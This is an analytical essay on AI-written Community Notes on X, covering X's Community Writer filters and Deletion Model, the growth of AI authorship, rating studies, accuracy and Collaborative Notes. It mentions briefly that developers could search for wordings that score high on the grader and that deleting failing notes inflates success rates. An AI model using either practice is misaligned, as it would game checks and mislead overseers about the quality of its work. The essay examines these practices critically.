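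Developers can call the same scoring function before they submit a trial note. X allows 90 requests every 15 minutes, enough to score 90 versions of each of the 50 notes in about half a day. A writer that passes after such a search can find wording that scores high, but that doesn't mean it writes good notes. The harm is limited, because people rate everything the writer submits afterwards and its quota changes with their ratings.

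This double use could make ClaimOpinion's errors harder to correct. If it underrates some type of note, perhaps one that explains the background instead of contradicting a claim, the Community Writer will tend to discard such drafts and outside developers will learn to avoid them. Contributors will then rate few AI-written notes of that type, leaving little evidence for correcting the model. Relying on the same model to select notes could also push separate writers towards the uniform style that Li and colleagues feared.

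### Rejecting drafts and deleting notes

The selected drafts go through a series of filters called rejectors. The most important for this subject is the Helpfulness Rejector, a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. It predicts whether a note will become Helpful on a given post, and it can search the web, as the writing models can. The system runs it five times on each draft. Its threshold is stricter for the larger feeds, and within the two largest it is stricter still for posts the Notable Post Model scored low. Miller and colleagues give separate test results for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, but not for this rejector or for ClaimOpinion, so there is no published figure for how well either predicts people's verdicts on AI-written drafts.

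The Recent Context Rejector's prompt includes the draft, the 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 recent failures. It should reject only drafts that repeat a specific mistake. X releases its note data with a 48-hour delay, so the team takes all 200 examples from the Community Writer's own submissions. The failures include notes that the system deleted before contributors had reached a verdict. These are labeled as failures because a model predicted from a few ratings that they would fail.

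The Screenshot Rejector compares a post's images or video with screenshots of the sources a draft cites. If a draft claims that a video comes from an older event, the source must contain the same video. This filter follows written instructions about evidence and comes closest to checking accuracy. A draft that fails gets three more attempts and must pass all of them. A draft with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would get through 56% of the time, compared with 50% if it had only one attempt.

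After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model predicts its eventual status from its early ratings. The model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs are counts of favourable, middling and unfavourable ratings and of the reasons given, split by whether the contributors are on the positive side, on the negative side or near the middle of the viewpoint scale. The team trained it on up to ten snapshots from the first 30 ratings of each past note, because the information available when the model is in use is equally incomplete.

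The system checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if the model's confidence is very high, and it requires less confidence from the fifth rating on. A deleted note still counts against the writer's quota, so the team can't flood contributors with notes and delete the failures.

Deletion saves volunteers from rating hopeless notes, but it also prevents further ratings that could show the deletion was wrong. If the Community Writer deletes a note after its fourth rating and the next twenty would have been favourable, the team can't detect the mistake from the Community Writer's own record. They can test the Deletion Model on notes by other writers, which the Community Writer can't delete. Most of those notes never get a verdict, but when contributors do reach one, the team can compare it with what the model would have predicted early on. Miller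 and colleagues ran the model on other writers' past notes in this way, but did so to make the deletion rates comparable.

### How much of Community Notes is AI-written

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. On average, then, each received about 40% as many ratings as a note by anyone else. This is good for volunteers and is what the team intended, but a learned rater trained on the results gets labels for AI-written notes that are based on fewer votes.

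The AI-written share grew quickly. The R Street Institute counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025, or 0.2% of the total. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that by mid-November one AI account was the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September, 174 of them rated Helpful. There were eight AI accounts at the time. An analysis published by the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day.

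Output reached 8,109 notes in February 2026, and in March AI writers supplied 12.7% of all notes. According to a count by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

X itself produced most of the output from these accounts, which Indicator had assumed were run by hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that in September the six accounts powered by the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all Helpful notes. The Community Writer calls the same public functions as its rivals, but DiResta points out that X can afford far more drafts and has free access to posts on its own platform, which outsiders must pay for.

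Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human writing. They report 86% more Helpful notes a day in September 2026 than just before the API opened. If 55% of the new total came from the Community Writer, all other writers together produced about 16% fewer Helpful notes than a year earlier. The estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different days and some statuses may still have changed. R Street Institute found no fall in the number of human-written notes up to March 2026, so the drop may have come later. Alternatively, people may be writing as many notes as before but having fewer rated Helpful, perhaps because the available ratings have already gone to an AI-written note.

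For learned raters, the change in the mix of human-written and model-written notes matters more than its cause. A predictor trained on the latest Helpful notes in September 2025 would have learned almost entirely from human writing, while one trained a year later would have gotten most of its positive examples from the Community Writer.

### The drafts nobody rated

Contributors rate only the drafts that pass the Community Writer's filters, so the labels cover a selected subset of what it writes. In its largest feed, over the four weeks of June, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted a note on 8,981 of them. Contributors found 946 of these notes helpful, or 10.5%. Nobody rated the drafts for the other 67,806 posts. Some of those posts got another attempt later, after moving to a smaller feed or a retry queue, but the rejected drafts stayed unrated.

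The 10.5% gives a fair idea of how often the filters were right to let a draft through, but no information about how often they were right to reject one. Miller and colleagues' figures are compatible with 0.5% of the rejected drafts being ones that would have become Helpful, and also with 5%. At 0.5%, the filters kept 946 good notes and lost about 340, an excellent result. At 5%, they lost about 3,400, more than three times as many as they kept.

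Submitting a random sample of rejected drafts could distinguish the two cases. A 1% sample, submitted regardless of scores, would have added about 24 notes a day, or 678 in total. If 34 of them had become Helpful, the estimated share of Helpful notes would be 5%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. Volunteers would have spent some time on poor notes, and the hit rate would have been slightly lower. Many of the notes would also have remained undecided for lack of ratings, as most notes do.

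Neither the paper nor its appendices describe any such sampling. The one random step they mention applies when drafts from both writing models pass every filter. The system then submits CN Grok's note and, on a random 10% of posts, may also submit Grok 4.20's. Those extra notes can help compare the two models, but because they have passed all the rejectors, they can't show what the rejectors wrongly discard.

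Selective labels can also make the next version of a filter worse. Suppose the current Helpfulness Rejector correctly removes every draft that mistakes satire for a factual claim. Contributors then never rate such drafts, so a new rejector trained on the Community Writer's record would have no failed notes of this kind to learn from and might let the fault through. If the current rejector instead wrongly removes a type of note that people would like, the error lasts longer, because no favourable ratings can accumulate to correct it.

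Human-written notes fill some of these gaps, because they don't have to pass the Community Writer's filters. People make mistakes about satire and write the kinds of note that the models avoid. But as the tests with citations showed, a feature that goes with high ratings in human-written notes may be unrelated to ratings in model-written ones, so ratings of human-written notes are an imperfect substitute for ratings of the rejected drafts.

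Training on both kinds of notes creates a further problem, because the AI-written notes have passed heavy filtering while the human-written ones include weak notes as well as good ones. A model could learn that the Community Writer's typical phrasing predicts success, even if the AI-written notes' advantage comes entirely from the filtering. It would then overrate an unfiltered draft in the same style.

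Developers could look for this effect by training or testing on the two groups separately. Miller and colleagues don't describe such a separation for ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector or CN Grok. They do say that the harassment classifier in the entry test was trained on human-written notes, which leaves open how well it works on the AI-written notes it now screens. X published ClaimOpinion's training code in 2025, when AI-written notes were still rare, so its original version must also have been trained mostly on human-written notes.

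### What contributors still decide

Miller and colleagues argue that people remain in charge because the API changes how notes are written, not how they are shown. An AI-written note has to pass the same bridging algorithm as any other. Users' requests determine which posts enter the feeds, past ratings shape the models, and new ratings trigger deletions. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had made the underlying argument that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who drafts them.

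This is a safeguard against bad notes. The Helpfulness Rejector can't publish anything, however confident its predictions, and a model that wrongly predicts which notes people will like will soon lose its quota. The safeguard is much weaker against the loss of good notes, because contributors can't approve a draft they never see. DiResta concludes that X has taken back much of the power it once gave users, even though a community-based filter remains.

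People can still write the missing notes themselves, and often do. AI writers had proposed no notes on 30% of the posts with a Helpful note, and all of the notes on another 42%. Miller and colleagues read the 42% as a sign that contributors saw the AI-written note, found it helpful and felt no need for an alternative. That is plausible for many of these posts, but others may have had no human-written note anyway, because nobody with the time and knowledge to write one came across them.

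Miller and colleagues measure success by contributors' approval. They also report speed, views and the number of ratings used, but they didn't have anyone check a sample of the Community Writer's notes for accuracy. As evidence that Community Notes are generally accurate, they cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. That study was published before X admitted any AI writers.

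## Do AI-written notes earn better ratings, and are they more accurate?

It is hard to tell from X's overall figures whether contributors prefer AI-written notes, because AI-written and human-written notes tend to appear on different posts, at different times and to different people. Even a clear preference wouldn't show that AI-written notes are more accurate.

Li and Bakker got closest to a fair comparison by running their own AI writer. From 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, it submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. The analysis used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors and excluded notes by other AI writers.

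The AI writer skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% because it found too little evidence. It also screened its drafts with ClaimOpinion. The study therefore compares filtered AI-written notes with human-written notes on only the posts the AI writer chose. Some of the skipped posts did deserve a note. A human-written note became Helpful on 7.8% of the posts skipped as unlikely to mislead and on 12.2% of those skipped for lack of evidence, but the comparison excludes these notes.

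### Why the raw outcomes mislead

X gave 13.1% of the AI writer's notes Helpful status, which gets a note published, compared with 18.0% of the human-written notes. But it also gave a smaller share of the AI writer's notes Not Helpful status (1.1% against 4.1%), and the average helpfulness scores were almost the same (0.25 against 0.24).

Much of this comes from timing. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write a note as soon as they saw a post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66.0% of their notes before the AI-written one arrived. Later notes are displayed for less time and less prominently. The median AI-written note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human-written note.

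Regularisation, with its fixed penalty, then lowers the score of a sparsely rated note even if contributors like it just as much. Suppose that a note's $n$ ratings point to a score of $m$ on average, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and that the penalty pulls as hard as $k$ extra ratings pointing to zero. The estimated score is then

$$i_n = \frac{n}{n + k}\, m.$$

If $m = 0.5$ and, for illustration, $k = 10$, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.42 and passes the threshold of 0.40. A note with 22 ratings scores 0.34 and stays undecided, although contributors liked both equally. Because they had too few ratings, 23% of the AI-written notes and 15% of the human-written ones had no score.

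When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the gap nearly closed. The 190 AI-written notes received a median of 54 ratings and the 215 human-written ones a median of 57, and 21.6% of the AI-written notes became Helpful, compared with 22.8% of the human-written ones. So the AI writer's deficit seems to come mostly from lower exposure. The AI-written notes didn't do better in this comparison either, though the sample is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

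Requiring a minimum number of ratings also removes the gap. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI-written and 27.0% of the human-written ones were Helpful. This is weaker evidence, because X shows Helpful notes to everybody, so they may collect many of their ratings after they become Helpful. The requirement also keeps only 42% of the AI-written notes, compared with 64% of the human-written ones.

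### Modelling each rating

Li and Bakker's main remedy was to analyse the individual ratings instead of the verdicts. A favourable rating counts as 1 whether the note has five ratings or five hundred, so regularisation of the note's score no longer matters. Their model predicts each rating from the kind of author and the contributor's position $f_u$ on the viewpoint scale, where negative values lean left and positive values lean right. It also allows for some notes being better than others and some contributors being more lenient. The estimated advantage of an AI-written note is

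$$A(f_u) = 0.104 - 0.087 f_u - 0.190 f_u^2.$$

For a contributor in the middle of the scale, AI-written notes have a rating advantage of 0.104, which is large given that human-written notes average 0.785 there. The advantage is 0.100 at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.013 at +0.5 on the right. On the fitted quadratic curve, it falls to zero at about −1.0 and +0.55, and human-written notes rate higher beyond those points. Such a curve is least reliable at its ends, so the exact crossing points are unreliable, but the difference between left and right also appears when the model uses three groups instead of a curve.

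| Contributors | Average share of ratings that were "helpful": AI-written notes | Human-written notes | Modelled advantage of AI-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The percentages weight every note equally and are unadjusted, so they show a clearer advantage for AI-written notes on the right than the model does. Li and Bakker conclude that AI-written notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. Their evidence is good in the centre and on the left, but weak on the right.

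The imbalance matters for publication because the bridging algorithm attributes one-sided approval partly to shared viewpoint. An extra ten points of approval from only the centre and left will raise a note's helpfulness score less than the same increase from everyone would.

The advantage fell to 0.066 when the statistical model allowed for differences between posts instead of between notes, and it was 0.096 on posts that had both kinds of note. It was largest for health (0.170) and conspiracy theories (0.145), where authoritative sources are easy to find. On posts about AI-generated content it was 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero.

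### The same people judging both notes

Contributors choose what to rate, and a note that arrives hours late may reach different people than an early one. As a second remedy, Li and Bakker recomputed the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. These raters closely resembled other contributors in leniency and viewpoint.

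The AI-written notes scored 0.21 on average and the human-written ones 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the AI-written notes scored 0.019 higher, which is statistically significant but small compared with a publication threshold of 0.40. Helpful status went to 2.4% of the AI-written notes and 1.9% of the human-written ones, which is not a significant difference. Both shares are low because each note had only about eight ratings left.

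A direct count gives a similar result. In 21,978 cases, one person rated both an AI-written and a human-written note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, rated the AI-written note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human-written note higher in 13.2%. When the ratings differed, the AI-written note was rated higher 54.4% of the time.

Even in this comparison, one note can influence how people rate another. Someone who has just read a good human-written note may find a later AI-written one redundant, or may find it more convincing because they already know the facts.

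Together, the estimates suggest that contributors prefer this writer's notes to others, but only slightly when the same people judge both. The ten-point advantage in the centre of the scale is near the top of the range of estimates.

### What contributors liked and disliked

Contributors gave at least one reason with 88.1% of the ratings, and Li and Bakker compared the reasons given for AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. Contributors praised the sources in 58.2% of the favourable and middling ratings of AI-written notes, against 51.2% for human-written notes. In unfavourable and middling ratings, they complained less often about argumentative or biased language in AI-written notes (15.4% against 22.3%) and about missing or unreliable sources (21.8% against 26.5%).

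The AI writer's main weakness was judging whether a post needed correcting. Raters selected "Note not needed" in 36.6% of the unfavourable and middling ratings of its notes, compared with 25.7% for human-written notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally, even though it was instructed to look for signs of satire and read the replies.

R Street Institute found the same fault across AI writers. For example, one note correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only joking about the character. A low rating for such a note is evidence that raters didn't want it, not that it was inaccurate.

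### Comparing all AI writers with all human writers

AI writers had a much larger advantage in R Street Institute's study, which covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. De and colleagues found a smaller gap for notes from early February to early May 2026. In their data, 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written notes became Helpful, even though the median AI-written note had fewer ratings (12, compared with 23).

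Li and Bakker's raw figures show the opposite, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. On the posts their AI writer selected, human-written notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time. That is twice R Street Institute's average for human-written notes and equal to its figure for AI-written ones. X gave AI writers posts that users had already flagged, and during Li and Bakker's study those posts were all in English. Human contributors write about anything, including cryptocurrency scams, in any language. They also classified 17.6% of the posts they annotated as not misleading, a classification AI writers can't use in the notes they submit.

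AI-written notes did better on every main topic R Street Institute examined, so differences in subject matter don't account for the gap. On politics, for example, the rates were 15.8% for AI-written notes and 5.7% for other notes. But two political posts can still differ in language, audience and how many people want a correction.

Choosing suitable posts is useful to a platform that wants more Helpful notes, but it is a different skill from writing a better note on a given post. A learned rater trained on all these notes without accounting for the post could fail to separate the two.

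R Street Institute also calculated a verdict success rate, which leaves out undecided notes:

$$\text{verdict success rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful}}{\text{Helpful} + \text{Not Helpful}}.$$

The measure was 88.8% for AI-written notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human-written ones (35,118 of 51,248). It is meant to separate the quality of notes from the shortage of ratings, so that an excellent note that only three people have seen doesn't count as a failure.

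This calculation leaves out most notes, though, because only 20% of the AI-written notes and 13% of the human-written ones had a verdict. Many of the others had plenty of ratings. A note can also stay undecided because its support comes mainly from one political side, so a writer of divisive notes can have the same verdict success rate as a writer whose notes appeal to both sides.

A writer can also improve its rate by deleting notes instead of writing better ones. Suppose it has 100 notes, of which 18 would become Helpful and 8 would become Not Helpful. Its rate would be 69%. If it deleted six of those eight before contributors reached a verdict, its rate would be 90%. The Community Writer's Deletion Model deletes notes in this way. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the share of Not Helpful notes, so they count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes in their comparisons.

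If AI writers had deleted about 1,900 failing notes early (6% of all AI-written notes), that alone would have produced the whole gap in the verdict success rate in R Street Institute's data. The number they actually deleted in those months is unknown. Part of the gap may well be real, though, because Li and Bakker's timing-matched AI-written notes also had a lower Not Helpful rate than human-written notes (2.1% against 6.1%).

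R Street Institute applies each AI writer's success rate among notes that received a verdict to 7,040 notes it considers under-reviewed. It projects that 6,193 of them, or 88%, would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This assumes that notes without a verdict resemble notes with one, which is the usual mistake with selective labels, and that enough ratings would produce a verdict. In Li and Bakker's study, only 29.4% of the AI-written notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful and 0.9% were Not Helpful, so about 70% remained undecided. Political division may have kept some of those notes undecided, and R Street Institute excluded such notes from its projection, but 88% still looks far too high.

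Verdict success rates also varied widely between AI writers. The seven most productive accounts all had rates above 86%, while two smaller ones had rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average.

### Whether the AI label affects the ratings

X tells contributors which notes are AI-written, in purple text on the rating form, so the ratings in all of these studies may reflect reactions to the label as well as to the note. The label may account for part of the higher ratings if contributors assume that a machine is impartial, or it may have lowered the ratings if they distrust AI.

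De and colleagues found that 4.8% of suggestions on Collaborative Notes, which a language model drafts and contributors help revise, objected to the use of AI. This is only weak evidence about how raters judge AI-written notes, since people who write suggestions are unusually active, and someone who objects to AI may still rate a good note favourably.

The R Street Institute says it can't tell whether contributors rate notes differently when they recognise them as AI-written, and experiments would be a better way to find out. X could show the same note to two randomly chosen groups of contributors, and label it as AI-written for only one group. Because the note is the same, the difference between the groups' ratings would be the effect of the label.

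An experiment could also help explain why the advantage is weaker among right-leaning contributors. They may react more negatively to the label, dislike the sources, or both. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, and cited X in 4.2%, compared with 18.7%. The existing ratings can't separate the two explanations.

The label could also mislead a learned rater that doesn't receive it, such as ClaimOpinion. If contributors mark notes down because of the label, a model trained on their ratings can only connect the lower ratings with the wording. It would learn to underrate notes with phrasing typical of AI, even when a person wrote them.

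### Helpfulness is not accuracy

Helpful status is some evidence that a note is accurate, because people can follow the links and reject a false note, but a false note can still be rated helpful and an accurate one can fail to be.

Accurate notes often fail to win enough agreement to appear. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes about fifty notes that tried to correct a false claim that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 votes, and none of those notes appeared. Biased contributors can also distort which notes appear. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small minority could keep helpful notes from being published.

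NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, reported in October 2026 that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard had identified about the US midterm elections. Only 13 posts had a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. These figures measure coverage and don't show whether the notes that did appear were accurate or how many were AI-written.

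The reassuring evidence on accuracy comes from before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't cover AI-written notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals rated 205 notes in the COVID-19 study that Miller and colleagues cite, and found nearly all of them accurate. However, authoritative sources are unusually easy to find on COVID-19. According to X's *Introduction* to the programme, professional reviewers in its pilot also rated most notes highly on accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate.

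Reporters have examined AI-written notes but have not measured how often they are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes numerous notes that were inaccurate or lacked important context. One AI writer seemed to lack the information that Donald Trump was serving a second term as president. Contributors kept those notes from being published, which suggests that human ratings catch some errors.

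Inaccurate notes can mislead people even if they are never rated Helpful. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely saying that a genuine, current news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never became Helpful, but screenshots of it spread, and a US senator based a now-deleted post on it. An error rate calculated only from published notes would not count this case.

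Contributors' complaints give a rough indication of accuracy. In Li and Bakker's study, contributors called the note incorrect in 24.0% of the unfavourable and middling ratings of AI-written notes and 22.6% of those of human-written notes, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. AI-written notes received fewer unfavourable ratings, so contributors probably called them incorrect less often overall. But these complaints are opinions, and contributors may not notice a persuasive error.

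The quality of the sources is another indirect sign of accuracy. Li and Bakker used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. The AI writer's sources scored 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for people's sources. The ratings covered only 57.9% of the AI writer's links and 38.4% of the human ones. More importantly, a note that cites a reliable source can still be inaccurate if the article doesn't support what the note claims.

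How well contributors' votes protect readers depends on how often they approve false notes compared with accurate ones. Suppose that 5% of proposed AI-written notes are false. If false notes become Helpful half as often as accurate ones, 2.6% of published notes will be false. If contributors can't tell them apart, the share will remain 5%. None of the studies above measured what share of proposed AI-written notes are false, or how often the false ones become Helpful compared with accurate ones.

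Professional reviewers could measure how often published notes are false by checking a random sample of AI-written and human-written notes without knowing who wrote them. Errors may be rare in published notes, so the sample would have to be fairly large. If the error rates were 3% and 6%, reviewers would need about 750 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI writers had produced 5,673 Helpful notes by March 2026, which is enough for their half of the sample.

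## Collaborative Notes: AI drafts revised after human ratings

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which lets contributors request changes to an AI-written note, such as correcting a wrong date. Contributors could already keep an AI-written note from appearing, but they couldn't correct it. A language model writes a draft, people rate it and suggest improvements, and a model selects which suggestions go into the next version.

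### From request to locked note

At launch, only top writers could start a collaborative note, by requesting one on an English-language post. To qualify as a top writer, a contributor needs at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones and a hit rate of at least 4%. Miller and colleagues found that only 3.5% of note writers in June 2026 met this standard. Grok writes the drafts, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

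As De and colleagues describe it, the model then reads the post, the comments, any images or video and the existing notes, checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model. If a draft is rejected, the system tries up to ten more times. Contributors rate a draft that passes, and the bridging algorithm needs at least five ratings to score it.

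*X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that contributors needed a writing impact of 2 to suggest changes at launch. Writing impact reflects how well a contributor's own notes have done. When the system considers an update, it takes into account ratings, suggestions and any change in the underlying story. It drops revisions that barely differ from the current text. It replaces a Not Helpful version fairly readily but sets a very high bar for changing a Helpful one, unless that version is inaccurate. Contributors learn whether the system used their suggestion and why. A note locks after two weeks without changes.

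Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature could also make models smarter through continuous learning from feedback. If developers train on adopted suggestions, the training target will combine what people asked for with what a model accepted. A model that has a fact wrong may reject the suggestion that would have corrected it, and the record will then contain a rejected suggestion instead of a known error. This is a realistic worry with Grok, which, as Social Media Today pointed out at the launch, had already spread false information about a terrorist attack in France.

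### Which suggestions the model adopted

De and colleagues analysed all collaborative notes up to 5 May 2026. The data included 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only 10,601 of these were suggestions.

GPT-5.5 sorted the suggestions by intent, using categories that two of the researchers developed from a sample. About 40% challenged a claim in the note, 21% were about the programme's policies (often just "note not needed"), and 16% asked for more context. Smaller shares criticised the sources, expressed a value judgement, objected to AI or proposed changes to the wording.

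A second model, Grok 4.20, compared each suggestion with the old and new versions and labelled it adopted, partly adopted or not adopted. It labelled 37.7% of source critiques and 31.3% of wording changes as adopted or partly adopted, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgements.

De and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's labels against people's. On 100 new suggestions, its kappa with the two annotators was 0.78 and 0.85 for intent, close to the 0.88 between the annotators. It also matched them well on evidence but much less well on actionability. They report no human check of Grok's adoption labels, although the adoption rates depend on them. The prompt for those labels comes word for word from X's own code for Collaborative Notes, so the rates reflect X's definition of adoption.

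That definition favours concrete suggestions. Grok had to answer "no" when in doubt, and "yes" or "partially" only if the text had changed in a way the contributor specifically suggested. The match is obvious when someone asks for a better source than Wikipedia and the next version cites a government report. But if someone calls a note biased and the next version is more neutral, Grok may well answer "no".

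Some suggestions also can't be adopted by rewriting. One contributor asked X to delete the note and stop writing notes with AI, and any new version goes against that request. A new version also goes against "note not needed", the main complaint about AI-written notes in general. A low adoption rate for such comments shows that little can be done with them through revision, but not that the model misjudged them.

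The rates cover 7,004 suggestions, about two thirds of the total, presumably because the rest had no later version for Grok to compare with the earlier one. If the remaining third had the same mix of types and none of those suggestions led to a change, the overall adoption rate for source critiques would be about 25%.

### Why the best version always looks better

De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes notes more helpful. As evidence, they first report that the best-scoring and final versions of a note both scored significantly higher than the first draft (p < 0.001 for both).

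With enough notes, comparing each note's highest-scoring version with its first draft would almost certainly show a significant gain even if revision did nothing. Each score comes from a limited number of ratings and is partly luck, so picking the highest score favors versions that were rated highly by chance. The candidates also include the first draft, so the best version can never score lower than the first draft.

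Suppose that three posts each get three versions, and that every version deserves a helpfulness score of exactly 0.30. The measured scores vary by chance:

| Post | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Best minus first | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.23 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.00 |

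The best version appears to be 0.12 points better than the first, although no note improved. This apparent gain grows with the number of versions. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of three equally good versions scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest-scoring of seven scores 1.35 too high. De and colleagues found larger gains for notes with more versions and took this as evidence that sustained revision drives improvement, but measuring gains at the best version would produce the same pattern even if revision improved nothing.

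The final version is a fairer choice because nobody picks it for its score. In the table, the average gain from first to last is zero, which is correct because there was no real improvement. X's update rules can still bias this comparison because they depend on the ratings. Post B's first draft scored above 0.40, the usual threshold for Helpful status, so X would probably not have revised it, and with only one version the post would drop out of the comparison. The average for the other two posts would then rise from 0.245 to 0.34, again without any real improvement.

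Few collaborative notes ever become Helpful, so this rule can't remove many good first drafts. Readily replacing Not Helpful versions may matter more, since some of them scored badly by chance and their replacements will tend to score better. The final-version result is therefore some evidence of improvement, but part of the gain probably comes from the update rules.

Even a real gain may not come from human feedback. The system also checks whether the story has changed, and a model that searches again six hours later may find a source that didn't exist before. To separate the effect of feedback from that of new information, X could randomly assign some notes to be revised with the suggestions and others without them, then collect new ratings for both.

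### Regression to the mean

De and colleagues also ran a regression on 285 revisions to see what predicted a change in score. The strongest predictor was the score before the revision, with a coefficient of −0.67, so a version that started 0.10 points higher than another was expected to gain 0.067 points less. They interpret this to mean that lower-quality notes have more room to improve.

Noise alone can produce a negative coefficient. Suppose a note's true quality is $q$ and revision leaves it unchanged. The score before the revision is $s_1 = q + e_1$ and the score after it is $s_2 = q + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors. The measured change is $e_2 - e_1$. A lucky first score has a high $e_1$, which raises the starting score and lowers the change. If $k$ is the share of the variation in starting scores that comes from error, the regression coefficient will be

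$$b = -\frac{\text{Var}(e_1)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e_1)} = -k.$$

If two thirds of the variation were error, the coefficient would be −0.67 even though no note had changed in quality.

This is regression to the mean, and it has misled medical researchers. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, note that many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show a stronger effect in patients with very high blood pressure, but that the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a starting score and the change from it are always correlated, usually negatively.

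Chiolero and colleagues recommend a correction by Blomqvist for cases with only two measurements:

$$b_{\text{true}} = \frac{b_{\text{measured}} + k}{1 - k}.$$

With $k = 0.3$, the −0.67 becomes −0.53, so weaker notes still gain more. With $k = 0.5$ it becomes −0.34, and with $k = 0.67$ it becomes zero. The correction is only approximate here, because De and colleagues' regression also includes other predictors. They don't estimate $k$, but they could by splitting each version's ratings into two random halves and comparing the halves' scores.

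A large $k$ is plausible for notes with few ratings. If ratings of the same note have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of five ratings has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for fifty. Many of the differences between starting scores could then be noise.

### What the 285 revisions can show

The other coefficients in the regression don't have this problem. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* explains that once the starting score is included, analysing the change is mathematically the same as analysing the new score. The starting score's coefficient becomes 0.33 instead of −0.67, and the coefficients for types of suggestion stay the same.

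Revisions that adopted a challenge to one of the note's claims gained 0.085 points more than revisions that didn't, after adjusting for the other predictors. Revisions that adopted policy comments (0.086) or wording changes (0.081) had similar advantages. These are useful gains for a note just below the threshold of 0.40. The result for challenged claims is the strongest statistically, and it is plausible because a note with a wrong central claim is unlikely to win broad support until somebody corrects that claim.

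Adopted source critiques and requests for context had no significant advantage, although source critiques were the type adopted most often. Whether a suggestion was actionable made no significant difference either, but GPT-5.5 labelled this quality least reliably, and labelling errors tend to hide real effects.

All 285 revisions had adopted at least one suggestion, so the regression can compare types of adopted suggestion but can't show whether adopting suggestions is better than ignoring them. The sample is also small, at about 3% of roughly 8,500 revisions, and unusual, because both versions had to receive enough ratings for a score.

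De and colleagues propose choosing suggestions by how well similar ones have worked in the past, instead of leaving the choice entirely to a language model. This would use evidence from human ratings, but only about the kinds of suggestion the model has adopted. The model adopted just 1.2% of value judgements, so there is almost no record of what happens when a note takes one into account.

The people rating the notes also changed between versions. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. The bridging algorithm adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint, but not for why they return. If raters who disliked the first version lose interest and those who liked it return, the second version will score higher even if its text is no better.

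Comparing ratings from people who rated both versions would remove the effect of the changing audience. But contributors hear when X has adopted their suggestion, and may still rate the new version more favourably because they helped to write it.

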